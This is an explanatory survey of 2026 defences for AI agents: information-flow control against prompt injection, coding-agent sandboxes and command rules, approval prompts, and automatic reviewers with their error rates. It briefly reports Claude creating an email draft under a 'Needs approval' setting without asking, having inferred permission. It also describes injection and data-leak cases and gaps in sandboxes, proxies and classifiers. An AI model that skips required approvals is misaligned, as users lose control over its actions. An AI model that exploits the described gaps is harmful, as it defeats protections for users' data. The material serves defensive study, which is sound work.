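The planning that Prudentia adds doesn't weaken the enforcement. Prudentia changes the prompts and gives the model extra tools, while the code that checks labels stays the same. A bad plan wastes time or leads to an unnecessary question, but it doesn't get a forbidden call past the check.

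### Progent: rules without labels

A simpler approach is for developers to write rules about the tool calls themselves. *Progent* (2025) wraps an agent's tools in code that applies such rules. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), each rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions, and the developer can specify what happens instead when a rule blocks a call. For example, the rules for an inbox might permit reading, forbid deletion and allow sending only to addresses within the company.

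This is much easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL's interpreter, and it blocks the stranger outright. But the rules can't distinguish a recipient the user chose from one that came from a hostile email if both work for the company. They also don't prevent misleading text in the agent's answer.

Fixed rules fit some tasks badly, so Progent can also have a model write rules for each request and revise them as results come in. That brings back the problem of soft trust. The cryptography paper warns that a hostile tool result could lead the model to loosen the restrictions. Zhou and Zhang report that Progent requires approval before a policy expands, which prevents this only if the person approving understands the change.

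### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. No attacks succeeded against FIDES with policy checks on, while 152 succeeded against a basic agent without them. These figures reflect the researchers' corrections to AgentDojo's scoring, which had counted some blocked actions and harmless outcomes as successful attacks.

The protection was expensive. These are the shares of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked:

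| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Team chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. The paper reports that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner, shown in the middle column. That comparison is fair evidence that hiding data helps, but a buyer deciding whether to protect an agent at all needs the comparison with the unprotected agent.

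Many of the failures were by design. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the chat tasks require the agent to read something and decide what to do next, compared with 5% in the office suite. A typical banking task tells the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the same behavior a prompt injection relies on. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the variables or opened data it didn't need. FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. With the policy checks switched off, it completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent.

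*ATrust* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with Claude 3.5 Haiku, another old model. Under attack, the unprotected agent completed 61% of tasks and the agent with CaMeL completed 37%. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 10.8% to almost nothing. It did worst in travel, where completion under attack fell from 51% to 5%. A competitor may not have tuned CaMeL as carefully as its designers would, so these results are probably closer to the low end of its performance than to its best.

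Kolluri and colleagues object to the way earlier papers made this kind of comparison. They count a protected agent's task as complete only if it needed no human approval, then set the result beside an unprotected agent that nobody would let loose without approvals. Their own tests show both conditions. With GPT-5, the averages over five runs were:

| Design | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals used across all completed tasks |
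|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, approval for every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic agent with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia finished 72.7% of the tasks without asking for human approval. An agent with unlimited approvals, which is equivalent to an unprotected agent when nobody is attacking, finished 72.3%. On this benchmark, with a capable model, the protection made almost no difference to the number of tasks completed. With GPT-4o, Prudentia finished only 42.5% without approvals, fewer than FIDES, so its improvement over FIDES depends on a model that can plan with the rules in mind.

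Prudentia also uses more computation. With GPT-4o, it cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as a basic agent with label checks, though never more than seven cents. For agents that operate a graphical interface, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a CaMeL design and 29.6 times for a FIDES design. The FIDES overhead was so much higher because the design resends the full history to the planner at every step.

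Neither "no successful attacks" nor 72.7% will transfer directly to a real mailbox. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a clean test of the enforcement, but it depends on a list of where the attacks were, which nobody has for their own email. If users label more data as untrusted to be safe, the agent will complete fewer tasks, and if they miss a source, the result of no successful attacks no longer holds.

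### What the guarantees cover

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes CaMeL's guarantee in a small mathematical language for describing agents. Its central theorem, a form of noninterference, is that changing the untrusted input can't change any value that passes a check for trusted data. For example, if an email tool requires a trusted subject and body, an injected line can't change the contents of any email it sends. This holds however the attack is worded, because the proof makes no assumption about how models respond to text.

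FIDES guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which means that the agent's tool calls don't copy secrets into public places. Formally, let g be the combined effect on stored data of any sequence of tool calls the agent makes. If two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, differ only in their secrets, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must look the same to someone who can see only the public parts.

Both guarantees cover an attacker who controls outside data such as emails and web pages. The user's request, the tools and their descriptions, and the code that enforces the rules all count as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious tool descriptions, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who supplies the tool.

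### What an attacker can still do

An attacker can still hijack the quarantined model and make it write a false summary, even though it has no tools. Costa and colleagues mention an email that makes the summary come out empty. If the attacker's message leads the assistant to report that a supplier has changed its bank details, the user may pay the wrong account without any rule being broken. A stricter policy could require the content of outgoing messages to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send a summary of anyone's email.

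Costa and colleagues treat the answer shown to the user as harmless and check only tool calls. That is reasonable for plain text, but data can still leak through images and links in the answer, as Willison described. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, subject to the same rules as sending email.

Side channels remain as well. Explicit secrecy covers what a given sequence of calls does, but not what someone can learn from seeing which sequence the agent chose. Suppose the agent reads a confidential memo and looks up a hotel only if the memo confirms a trip. The hotel website's operator can infer from the visit that the trip is on, even though the agent never sent them the memo. The timing of calls and the size of network messages can also leak information. Costa and colleagues knowingly chose this weaker property, because ruling out such leaks would mean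 banning almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

Graphical interfaces make data harder to protect because a model has to interpret the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* found that misleading advertisements could redirect an agent even when a second model checked the page. The plan was safe from tampering, but a model still had to judge what to click on.

### When the labels, the rules or the user are wrong

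The enforcement code applies whatever labels and policies it is given. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, a sensible approximation, though someone may have shared the message more widely. They also say a classifier could upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted, but caution that this would weaken the guarantee, since an attacker would then need to fool only the classifier.

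Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who welcomed CaMeL as the first credible mitigation that didn't consist of more AI, was nervous about expecting this of ordinary users. Leaving the job to vendors is also hard. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) point out that CaMeL and FIDES apply the same fixed policies to every user. One traveller may want a specialist booking service to have her passport details, while another may not want any website to have them.

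Users also make mistakes when the system asks them to decide. In Prudentia, code determines when to show an approval prompt, so an injection can't suppress it. An attacker may still influence what the prompt displays, and Kolluri and colleagues left the design of a safe display to future work. Their finding that no attacks succeed on AgentDojo relies partly on soft trust, because it assumes that a person would recognise and reject every malicious call. Prudentia's best contribution may be how rarely it asks, since a user is more likely to read seven prompts than fifty.

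Finally, the model can make mistakes without an attacker's influence. If the planner misunderstands a trusted request and picks the wrong recipient, the decision carries the label T and the rule for trusted actions allows it. Information-flow control establishes who could have influenced a decision, but doesn't check whether the decision was good.

### What had shipped by late 2026

Developers can use several parts of these designs, mostly as options they must switch on. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft marked the feature as experimental.

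The announcement gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A stranger submits a report with instructions to read a file of passwords and post them as a public comment. In the configuration described, the model may read the report and start following the instructions, and the harness lets it open the file. But the file's contents are labeled "private", and the tool for posting comments accepts only public data, so the harness blocks the comment. With the default settings, the harness would have hidden the report's text from the main model by storing it in a variable.

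Some choices in this release weaken the guarantee. Data from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label one source leaves a gap and gets no warning. Microsoft acknowledges the problem and has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. Another setting turns every refusal into an approval prompt, which keeps the agent from getting stuck but lets a hurried user authorise an action the rule had blocked.

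Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub have also added experimental label checks to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The checks cover selected GitHub tools and don't yet extend to other MCP servers. GitHub's own server can supply the labels if a developer requests them. It marks material from public projects as public and untrusted, and material from private projects as private and trusted. But a private project can easily contain a complaint that an employee pasted in from a customer's email, and the agent would treat the customer's words as trusted.

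GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a simpler mechanism for automated jobs on GitHub. A project's maintainers set a minimum level of trust, and a filter removes anything below that level before the agent reads it. At the strictest setting, the agent sees only changes that have been merged into the project. Lower settings also allow comments from members, then from outside contributors. Maintainers can vouch for a comment by adding a label or an emoji.

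The filter is hard enforcement against anonymous strangers, but it would still treat a maintainer's stolen account as trusted. It also checks only incoming content, so it can't stop an agent from carrying information from one project to another. GitHub tracks where private data goes but doesn't yet use that record to block leaks.

These are tools for people who build agents or run software projects. Michael and Roesner tried five mainstream assistants in May and June 2026, including ChatGPT, Claude and Codex, and mostly found approval prompts and automatic reviewers. The products are closed-source, so the researchers couldn't tell what underlying rules, if any, they enforced.

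## Coding agents: command rules and operating-system sandboxes

Coding agents that run on a developer's own computer are easier to examine, because several have public source code. They also have more hard enforcement than most other agent products. A coding agent's main tool is the shell, which can run any program on the computer, so choosing which tools to give the agent doesn't limit it much. But the operating system can limit what those programs do.

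*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses, mostly in versions from July 2026. It describes how each one works but doesn't test how well it resists attack. The copy of Claude Code's source it uses dates from March, so it may miss later changes.

### One command through Codex

Suppose a developer asks an agent to get a project's tests working, and the model proposes the shell command `npm install`, which downloads the software packages the project depends on. These packages can run their own scripts as they install, so the command may execute code that neither the developer nor the model has read.

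In Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, four layers can affect this command: rules, hooks, a reviewing model and a sandbox.

A rule consists of the opening words of a command and a decision to allow it, ask the user or forbid it. Its author can attach examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests the rule against them when it loads the file. A developer might allow `git status`, which only reports changes, and attach `git push`, which uploads them, as an example that shouldn't match.

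Hooks are programs that the developer or an employer supplies. The harness runs them at fixed points, such as just before a tool call, and a hook can block the call. A hook can check more than the opening words of a command, such as whether the project is on a company's restricted list.

If no rule or hook determines how `npm install` is handled, Codex in its usual local setup runs it inside the sandbox. The command can write to the project folder, but network access is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The command fails because it can't reach the package server, and Codex needs approval to run it with wider access.

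OpenAI sends that request to the user unless she has chosen to have a model review it instead. This reviewer, named Guardian in the source code, receives the exact action and a condensed record of the conversation, and evaluates the action against a written policy. If Guardian takes too long or returns a malformed answer, the harness refuses the command.

With a sandbox in place, a person or a model has to judge only the commands that need more access than it allows. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers who get too many of these requests to adjust the sandbox before the reviewer, for instance by making a scratch folder writable. Each approval matters more because it gives a command access beyond the sandbox. For example, `npm install` also runs the packages' own scripts, which get whatever wider access the developer grants to the command.

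A developer can also turn off both the sandbox and the approval prompts, a setting OpenAI calls full access.

### The same command through Claude Code

Claude Code also has rules and hooks, and Codex has copied the names of Claude Code's hook events almost word for word. A rule that denies a command always holds. If no rule applies, the permission mode determines what happens next. In manual mode, a dialog asks the developer whether a command such as `npm install` may run. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode from August. In this mode, Claude Code ignores any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because such a rule would let commands skip the classifier.

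Once approved, `npm install` normally runs with the developer's full access to files and the network. Claude Code has a sandbox too, but according to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, users have to turn it on themselves with the `/sandbox` command.

By default, therefore, Codex runs an ordinary command in a sandbox and asks before widening the command's access, while Claude Code checks whether the command may run and then runs it without a sandbox.

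Claude Code's sandbox has two modes. One keeps the usual permission checks. The other, auto-allow mode, lets most commands run without a dialog as long as they stay inside the sandbox. If `npm install` tries to reach a server that isn't on the list of allowed hosts, Claude Code prompts the developer to refuse the connection, allow it once or add the server to the list.

Some commands don't work in the sandbox. When one fails for this reason, the model may propose running it outside the sandbox, which sends it back through the ordinary permission check. An administrator can disable this option. If the sandbox itself fails to start, for example because a component is missing on Linux, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. Administrators should turn on the separate setting that makes it stop instead.

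Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut the number of approval prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Having fewer prompts still addresses a security problem, because people who see prompts all day tend to approve them without reading.

### The limits of matching command text

Most of these rules match a command's wording, so a developer has to list every variant she wants to block. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) gives a practical example. Roy uses a coding agent on fluid-flow simulation software, where some files hold unpublished or licensed models that the agent must not read.

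Roy started with 14 rules against reading two protected locations. Five weeks and four revisions later, there were 586. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The last added none, but it still added 30 rules, because fifteen commands that Roy had blocked for a protected folder were not yet blocked for a single protected file. The rule language could not state that both locations needed the same protection.

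The list also stopped legitimate work. Over seven weeks the harness blocked 64 tool calls. In 54 of them, only one command in a chain had triggered a rule, but the harness blocked the whole chain.

Vendors' own checks also have gaps. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the command checkers of eight coding agents in November 2026 and found that every one allowed some actions that the policy forbade.

Rules are still a good way to stop an agent from making a foreseeable mistake, such as uploading unfinished work.

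### How the sandbox confines a command

On Linux, Codex and Claude Code use Bubblewrap, an open-source tool that starts a program with a restricted view of the computer. Codex makes the entire disk read-only for the program, then makes the permitted folders writable. The kernel, the core of the operating system, blocks writes anywhere else. Codex also gives the program a separate network with no outside connection and hides the computer's other running programs.

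On macOS, both products use Apple's built-in Seatbelt sandbox. The harness supplies a profile of what the program may do, and macOS checks the program's operations against it.

The limits also apply to every program the command starts. In the `npm install` example, they cover the packages' installation scripts, even though the command's text doesn't show what those scripts do.

By default, a confined command can write only in the project folder and its subfolders. Codex still keeps `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only. These folders can hold settings and scripts that Git or Codex will use later, possibly outside the sandbox.

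Reading is much less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the entire computer, including folders outside the project. Codex's read-only disk has a similar effect, according to Barbaste and colleagues. To hide other files from Claude Code, a developer can block her whole home folder and then allow the project folder again.

The simplest network limit is to block all access, as Codex does by default. Claude Code lets the sandboxed program connect only to a local proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the requested hostname against a list of allowed hosts. If the host is new, Claude Code asks the user, or blocks the request if an administrator has chosen that setting. Codex also has a network proxy, with rules that can allow or forbid particular hosts.

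Limits on file access and limits on network access are each weak without the other. If a confined program has an open network connection, it can send out any file it can read, including the private keys a developer uses to log in to other machines. If it has no network access but can write anywhere, it can change a file that an unconfined program will run later, such as the script that runs when a terminal window opens. The unconfined program can then connect to the network. Because both products leave most files readable by default, keeping those files secret depends mainly on the network limit.

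Codex's default sandbox guarantees that a command running inside it cannot write outside the permitted folders or contact another computer, even if an attacker wrote the command. This assumes that the kernel and the sandbox software work correctly and that nobody approves an exception. The guarantee doesn't protect the project itself, which a hostile command can still damage or fill with bad code.

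Configuration can weaken these limits considerably. Some programs accept instructions through local connections called sockets, and Anthropic warns that allowing access to the socket of Docker, a tool for running containers, effectively gives control of the whole computer. Claude Code also combines the lists of writable folders set by the administrator, the user and the project, so users and projects can extend the administrator's list. Accepting the settings that come with somebody else's project is therefore a security decision.

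### What the sandbox leaves uncovered

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules instead, and hooks and MCP servers also run outside the sandbox. When Claude operates other applications through the screen, it uses the user's real desktop. The output of a sandboxed command goes back into the model's prompt, so an attacker who can't get a shell command to send a file might still get one of these tools to do it.

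Developers can close part of this gap themselves. Anthropic has released its sandbox software separately, and anyone can use it to confine an MCP server. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example of doing the same with Codex's sandbox. But someone has to set this up for each server, and a server that needs the network will still have some route out.

Roy examined how permission rules combine with a sandbox that has this kind of split, and identified fifteen ways the contents of a protected file could reach the model. Both controls covered two of these routes, the sandbox alone covered seven, and the rules alone covered one. Neither covered the other five, which included reads by hooks and MCP servers. Roy based most of this classification on the vendor's documentation and on how shells behave. Roy saw the harness refuse two of the routes and did not try the other thirteen.

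The hardest problem is the compiler, which the agent starts and which must read the protected files to build the simulation software. Roy wanted a rule that let the compiler read a file but blocked the agent from reading it. The rules match text and file paths, and the sandbox restricts paths, so neither can allow or deny access based on which program is reading.

The list of allowed hosts also doesn't restrict what a program sends to those hosts, because Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic. A developer who allows a large site such as GitHub therefore allows uploads to every account there, including an attacker's. Anthropic warns that a program may also be able to reach unlisted hosts, because the proxy relies on the host name the program gives it. Organisations that need a stronger limit can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

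### Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Hermes and Pi

Five of the eleven harnesses in *Harness Engineering* had no built-in isolation for commands: OpenCode, Pi, Aider, Mistral Vibe and the personal assistant OpenClaw.

| Harness | Checks before a command runs | Isolation while it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Google) | One of four approval modes, from read-only planning to automatic approval of everything | Containers or Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, restricted processes on Windows |
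| OpenCode | Rules based on the command's grammar, which allow most actions inside the project by default | None |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | Fixed refusals, patterns for dangerous commands and an optional reviewing model | None on the user's own machine, but the user can run commands in a container or on a remote machine |
| Pi | None built in | None built in, but available as extensions |

Gemini CLI comes closest to Codex. It also removes passwords and access tokens from a command's environment, the values a program inherits when it starts. This complements the limits on files and hosts, because the command can't leak the tokens it doesn't receive.

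OpenCode parses each command as a programming-language tool would and works out which files it refers to. If the user chooses to always allow a `git commit`, the permission covers other commits but no other Git commands. This is more careful than matching raw text, but an approved command runs with all of the user's access, so no other safeguard limits the damage if the analysis is wrong.

Hermes refuses a short list of catastrophic commands, such as those that wipe a disk, even if the user turns off approval prompts. It reads the approval setting only at startup, so injected text can't change it later. When Hermes runs commands in a container, it skips its checks for dangerous commands because the container limits the damage. It still runs the checks if the user has given the container access to a folder on the host computer.

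OpenCode and Hermes have no sandbox, though each has more than half a million lines of code, so size alone does not determine whether a harness has one. Barbaste and colleagues had suspected from an earlier, smaller comparison that the largest harnesses were the ones with sandboxes. The new cases led them to conclude that developers choose where to put their safety effort.

Pi's developers chose not to build in a sandbox because they think a partial one inside the harness "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". They state in the documentation that Pi's tools run with the user's full permissions. Pi asks whether to trust a project before loading extensions and similar material from it, but the developers say explicitly that this is not a sandbox.

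Roy's classification supports part of this argument. A developer who turned on the sandbox and assumed it protected the files would be wrong about six of the fifteen routes. But the sandbox was the only control on seven others, so removing it would open those too. Keeping the sandbox and stating plainly what it covers seems better than having no sandbox, especially for users who will never install an extension.

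Another option is to make the boundary cover more of the agent's actions. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) released three prototype sandboxes that work with Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The agent runs as usual on the developer's computer but sends its commands to a separate Linux system, which can access only the folders the developer has chosen. The example for Pi also turns off Pi's built-in tools, so the agent reads and edits files inside the sandbox too.

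The prototypes have no network access by default. If the developer allows some hosts, a proxy can add secret keys to outgoing requests, so the keys never enter the sandbox. Willison argues that this matters most for people who use cheaper or locally run models, because those models make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

### Three kinds of isolation at Anthropic

A boundary also has to suit the people who work with it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains why the company isolates three of its products differently.

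The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. A layer called gVisor separates the code from the server's kernel, and the files disappear after the session. The code can't touch the user's computer, so Anthropic mostly has to protect its own systems and isolate customers from one another. This setup also limits the agent, which has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's local files.

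Claude Code works directly on a developer's machine. Anthropic relied on dialogs there because developers can usually read a shell command and judge its risk. It added the sandbox after finding that users were paying less attention to the dialogs.

Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for office work, and most of its users can't be expected to judge shell commands. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. The virtual machine can access only two folders on the disk, the one the user selects and one with Claude's settings. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine. The user can make the selected folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

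At first, the entire Cowork agent ran inside the virtual machine. This avoided a weakness of Claude Code's arrangement, in which a process outside the sandbox can be made to run a command unconfined. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop out and left only code execution inside, a change it says had little effect on security.

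Anthropic also moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. It now treats these servers like any other user-installed software and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. The claim that Cowork "runs in a virtual machine" therefore doesn't cover them.

Cowork's virtual machine didn't prevent one data leak that an outside researcher reported. A malicious file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service, so that host was on the allowed list. The proxy checked the destination but not whose account was receiving the data. Anthropic now blocks requests from the virtual machine to its service unless they carry the credential issued to that machine. It concluded that allowing a host means allowing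 everything a program can do there.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that project files could make Claude Code run an attacker's code before it asked the user whether to trust the project. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it processes those files.

Anthropic also describes a February 2026 test in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Training and classifiers didn't help because they are designed to catch departures from what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. Limiting which files Claude could read or which outside addresses it could reach would have prevented the leak, since such limits apply no matter who gives the instruction.

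In Anthropic's experience, widely used components such as gVisor and virtual machine software have been dependable, but a proxy that the company wrote itself failed in the data leak. Strong isolation also makes monitoring harder for security teams, because their software can't observe activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

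### From the end of 2025 to the end of 2026

At the end of 2025, Codex already confined commands by default on macOS and Linux. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025), its standard mode let the agent read files, make edits and run commands in the working folder without asking. Willison (2025) found in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that Codex used Seatbelt on macOS and the kernel features Landlock and seccomp on Linux. Commands could write only to approved folders and had no outgoing network connection by default.

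In September 2025, Codex had no sandbox for Windows, according to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or give the agent full access. By November 2026, Codex could enforce limits on file and network access on Windows, macOS and Linux. On Linux, Bubblewrap had replaced Landlock as the main mechanism.

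*Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, October 2026) reports that Copilot and the code editor Cursor now have built-in sandboxes, following Codex and Claude Code.

In June 2026 Google ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers, though businesses with the right licence can still use it. Its successor, Antigravity CLI, has no public source code, so outsiders can't check its sandbox the way Barbaste and colleagues checked Gemini CLI's.

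Claude Code's sandbox launched as a research preview in October 2025 and was still off by default in 2026. For subscribers who have never turned it on, the bigger change since October 2025 is that a classifier now approves most commands for them.

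## Approval prompts and automatic reviewers in five commercial assistants

Office assistants and chatbots also ask for approval. The scope of the user's answer depends on the product, so clicking "Allow" or "Deny" may not settle what the assistant can do. The answer might cover one email, every email the assistant ever sends, or access to a folder that the user can't easily revoke. Under some settings, a model answers the prompt and the user never sees it.

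Michael and Roesner examined permissions from the user's side in five products: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode (which works in a remote browser), and the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex. They set up each one in a clean environment with a new account, looked through the menus for permission settings, and granted a small amount of access where they could. They gave the chatbots access to an experimental Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a local folder. They then gave each assistant a task that needed this access, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the task in a new session under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the access and checked whether the assistant had lost it.

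This method shows what an assistant did in a handful of tasks, but not the code behind that behavior. An assistant that relies on a model may also behave differently next time, so the researchers reran any test that gave a surprising result in a fresh session.

### What the five assistants did

ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval most consistently. It did so for every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to turn the prompts off or approve anything in advance. A model-based check also seemed to be running, but it only made the product stricter. When the researchers asked for an email worded like a typical prompt injection, ChatGPT refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks.

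ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. The agent opened Gmail in that browser without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to access Gmail from the chat.

The Claude chatbot had three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected for email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the tool call was tagged as not requiring approval. Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unapproved draft does little harm, but no setting made Claude ask every time, and the only stricter option was to block the tool.

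Claude Cowork asked for permission before it used a folder or deleted files in it. New sessions started without these permissions, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had them when reopened. As far as the researchers could tell, users could permanently revoke the permissions only by uninstalling the app or through the operating system, if it allowed this.

Codex's switch for its automatic reviewer covered every tool in the session, so a user couldn't let the reviewer handle web requests while reviewing file deletions herself.

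### What has changed since June

Anthropic has since added modes that determine what each tool setting does. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* described them as follows in late November:

| Tool setting | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without the automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the automated check flags it | Runs |
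| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Refused | Refused | Refused |

A user who wants to be asked every time before a tool runs can now choose Manual mode or the new "Always ask" setting, which Anthropic is rolling out gradually. But Auto mode is becoming the default on individual and Team plans, and in that mode a tool set to "Needs approval" can still run without the user's approval. Michael and Roesner reported this as a violation of the user's setting, but it is now documented behaviour.

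"Always ask" applies only to the tool it is set for, and Anthropic warns that Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking. If the user later clicks "Always allow" for the first tool, even on her phone, that choice overrides "Always ask".

In an organisation, an administrator can remove Auto mode. In Cowork, members can save an "Always allow" answer for tools that can change data only if the administrator permits it. Owners can also block an action for everyone, such as sending email, while still letting Claude search it. Anthropic says individual users can't override this.

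The Cowork findings describe an older design. Since 6 October, new tasks on individual plans have run on Anthropic's servers and reached local files through the desktop app. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* states that Cowork checks each local file or tool against the user's permissions, but doesn't explain how to revoke an old task's access to a folder. Cowork must get explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file. That protection doesn't cover computer use, in which Claude clicks and types in the user's applications.

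The ChatGPT findings are a snapshot from May and June, and OpenAI may have changed those controls since.

### What a 93% approval rate can't show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97%. The company treats these rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to them.

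The 93% approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users read prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands, so a user who reads every one carefully will still approve nearly all of them. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Codex's automatic reviewer, which can't get bored, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Measuring attention would require knowing how many dangerous commands users approved, and the 93% figure doesn't separate those from harmless ones.

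It also leaves out the people who had stopped seeing prompts. In Anthropic's August data, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active terminal users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Users who do see prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably just poor, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a question about the whole task.

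Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to test whether people pay attention to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

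These testers were not working on their own projects, and people may guard their own computers more carefully. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, the testers had equally little at stake throughout the session, so fatigue explains their falling attention more easily than low stakes do.

People can supervise an agent without reading each prompt. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works only if users notice a problem before the damage is done. A sandbox reduces the number of prompts, and an automatic reviewer can answer many of those that remain.

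### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Auto mode lets Claude Code read files and edit the current project without review. A classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and most other actions.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and keeps text that an attacker planted in a web page or file from reaching the classifier directly. Anthropic accepts that the classifier also misses useful context as a result. If Claude proposes to cancel a computing job called "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether Claude found that name in a search or made it up.

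The decision has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision. Anthropic published error rates for both:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases where Claude overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
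| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the product bearable to use, since an agent would keep stalling if one in twelve of its harmless actions were blocked. But it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 real cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

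In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but accepted apparent permission from the user without checking whether it covered the action. For example, a developer who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic has since improved the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it for two weeks and then tested a hardened version, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were built to find weaknesses, so neither rate is an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work.

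### How Codex's reviewer differs

Codex's sandbox leaves its reviewer few decisions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

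Unlike Claude Code's classifier, this reviewer can see relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, though not its hidden reasoning. This lets it check where a detail came from, but also exposes it to text planted by an attacker.

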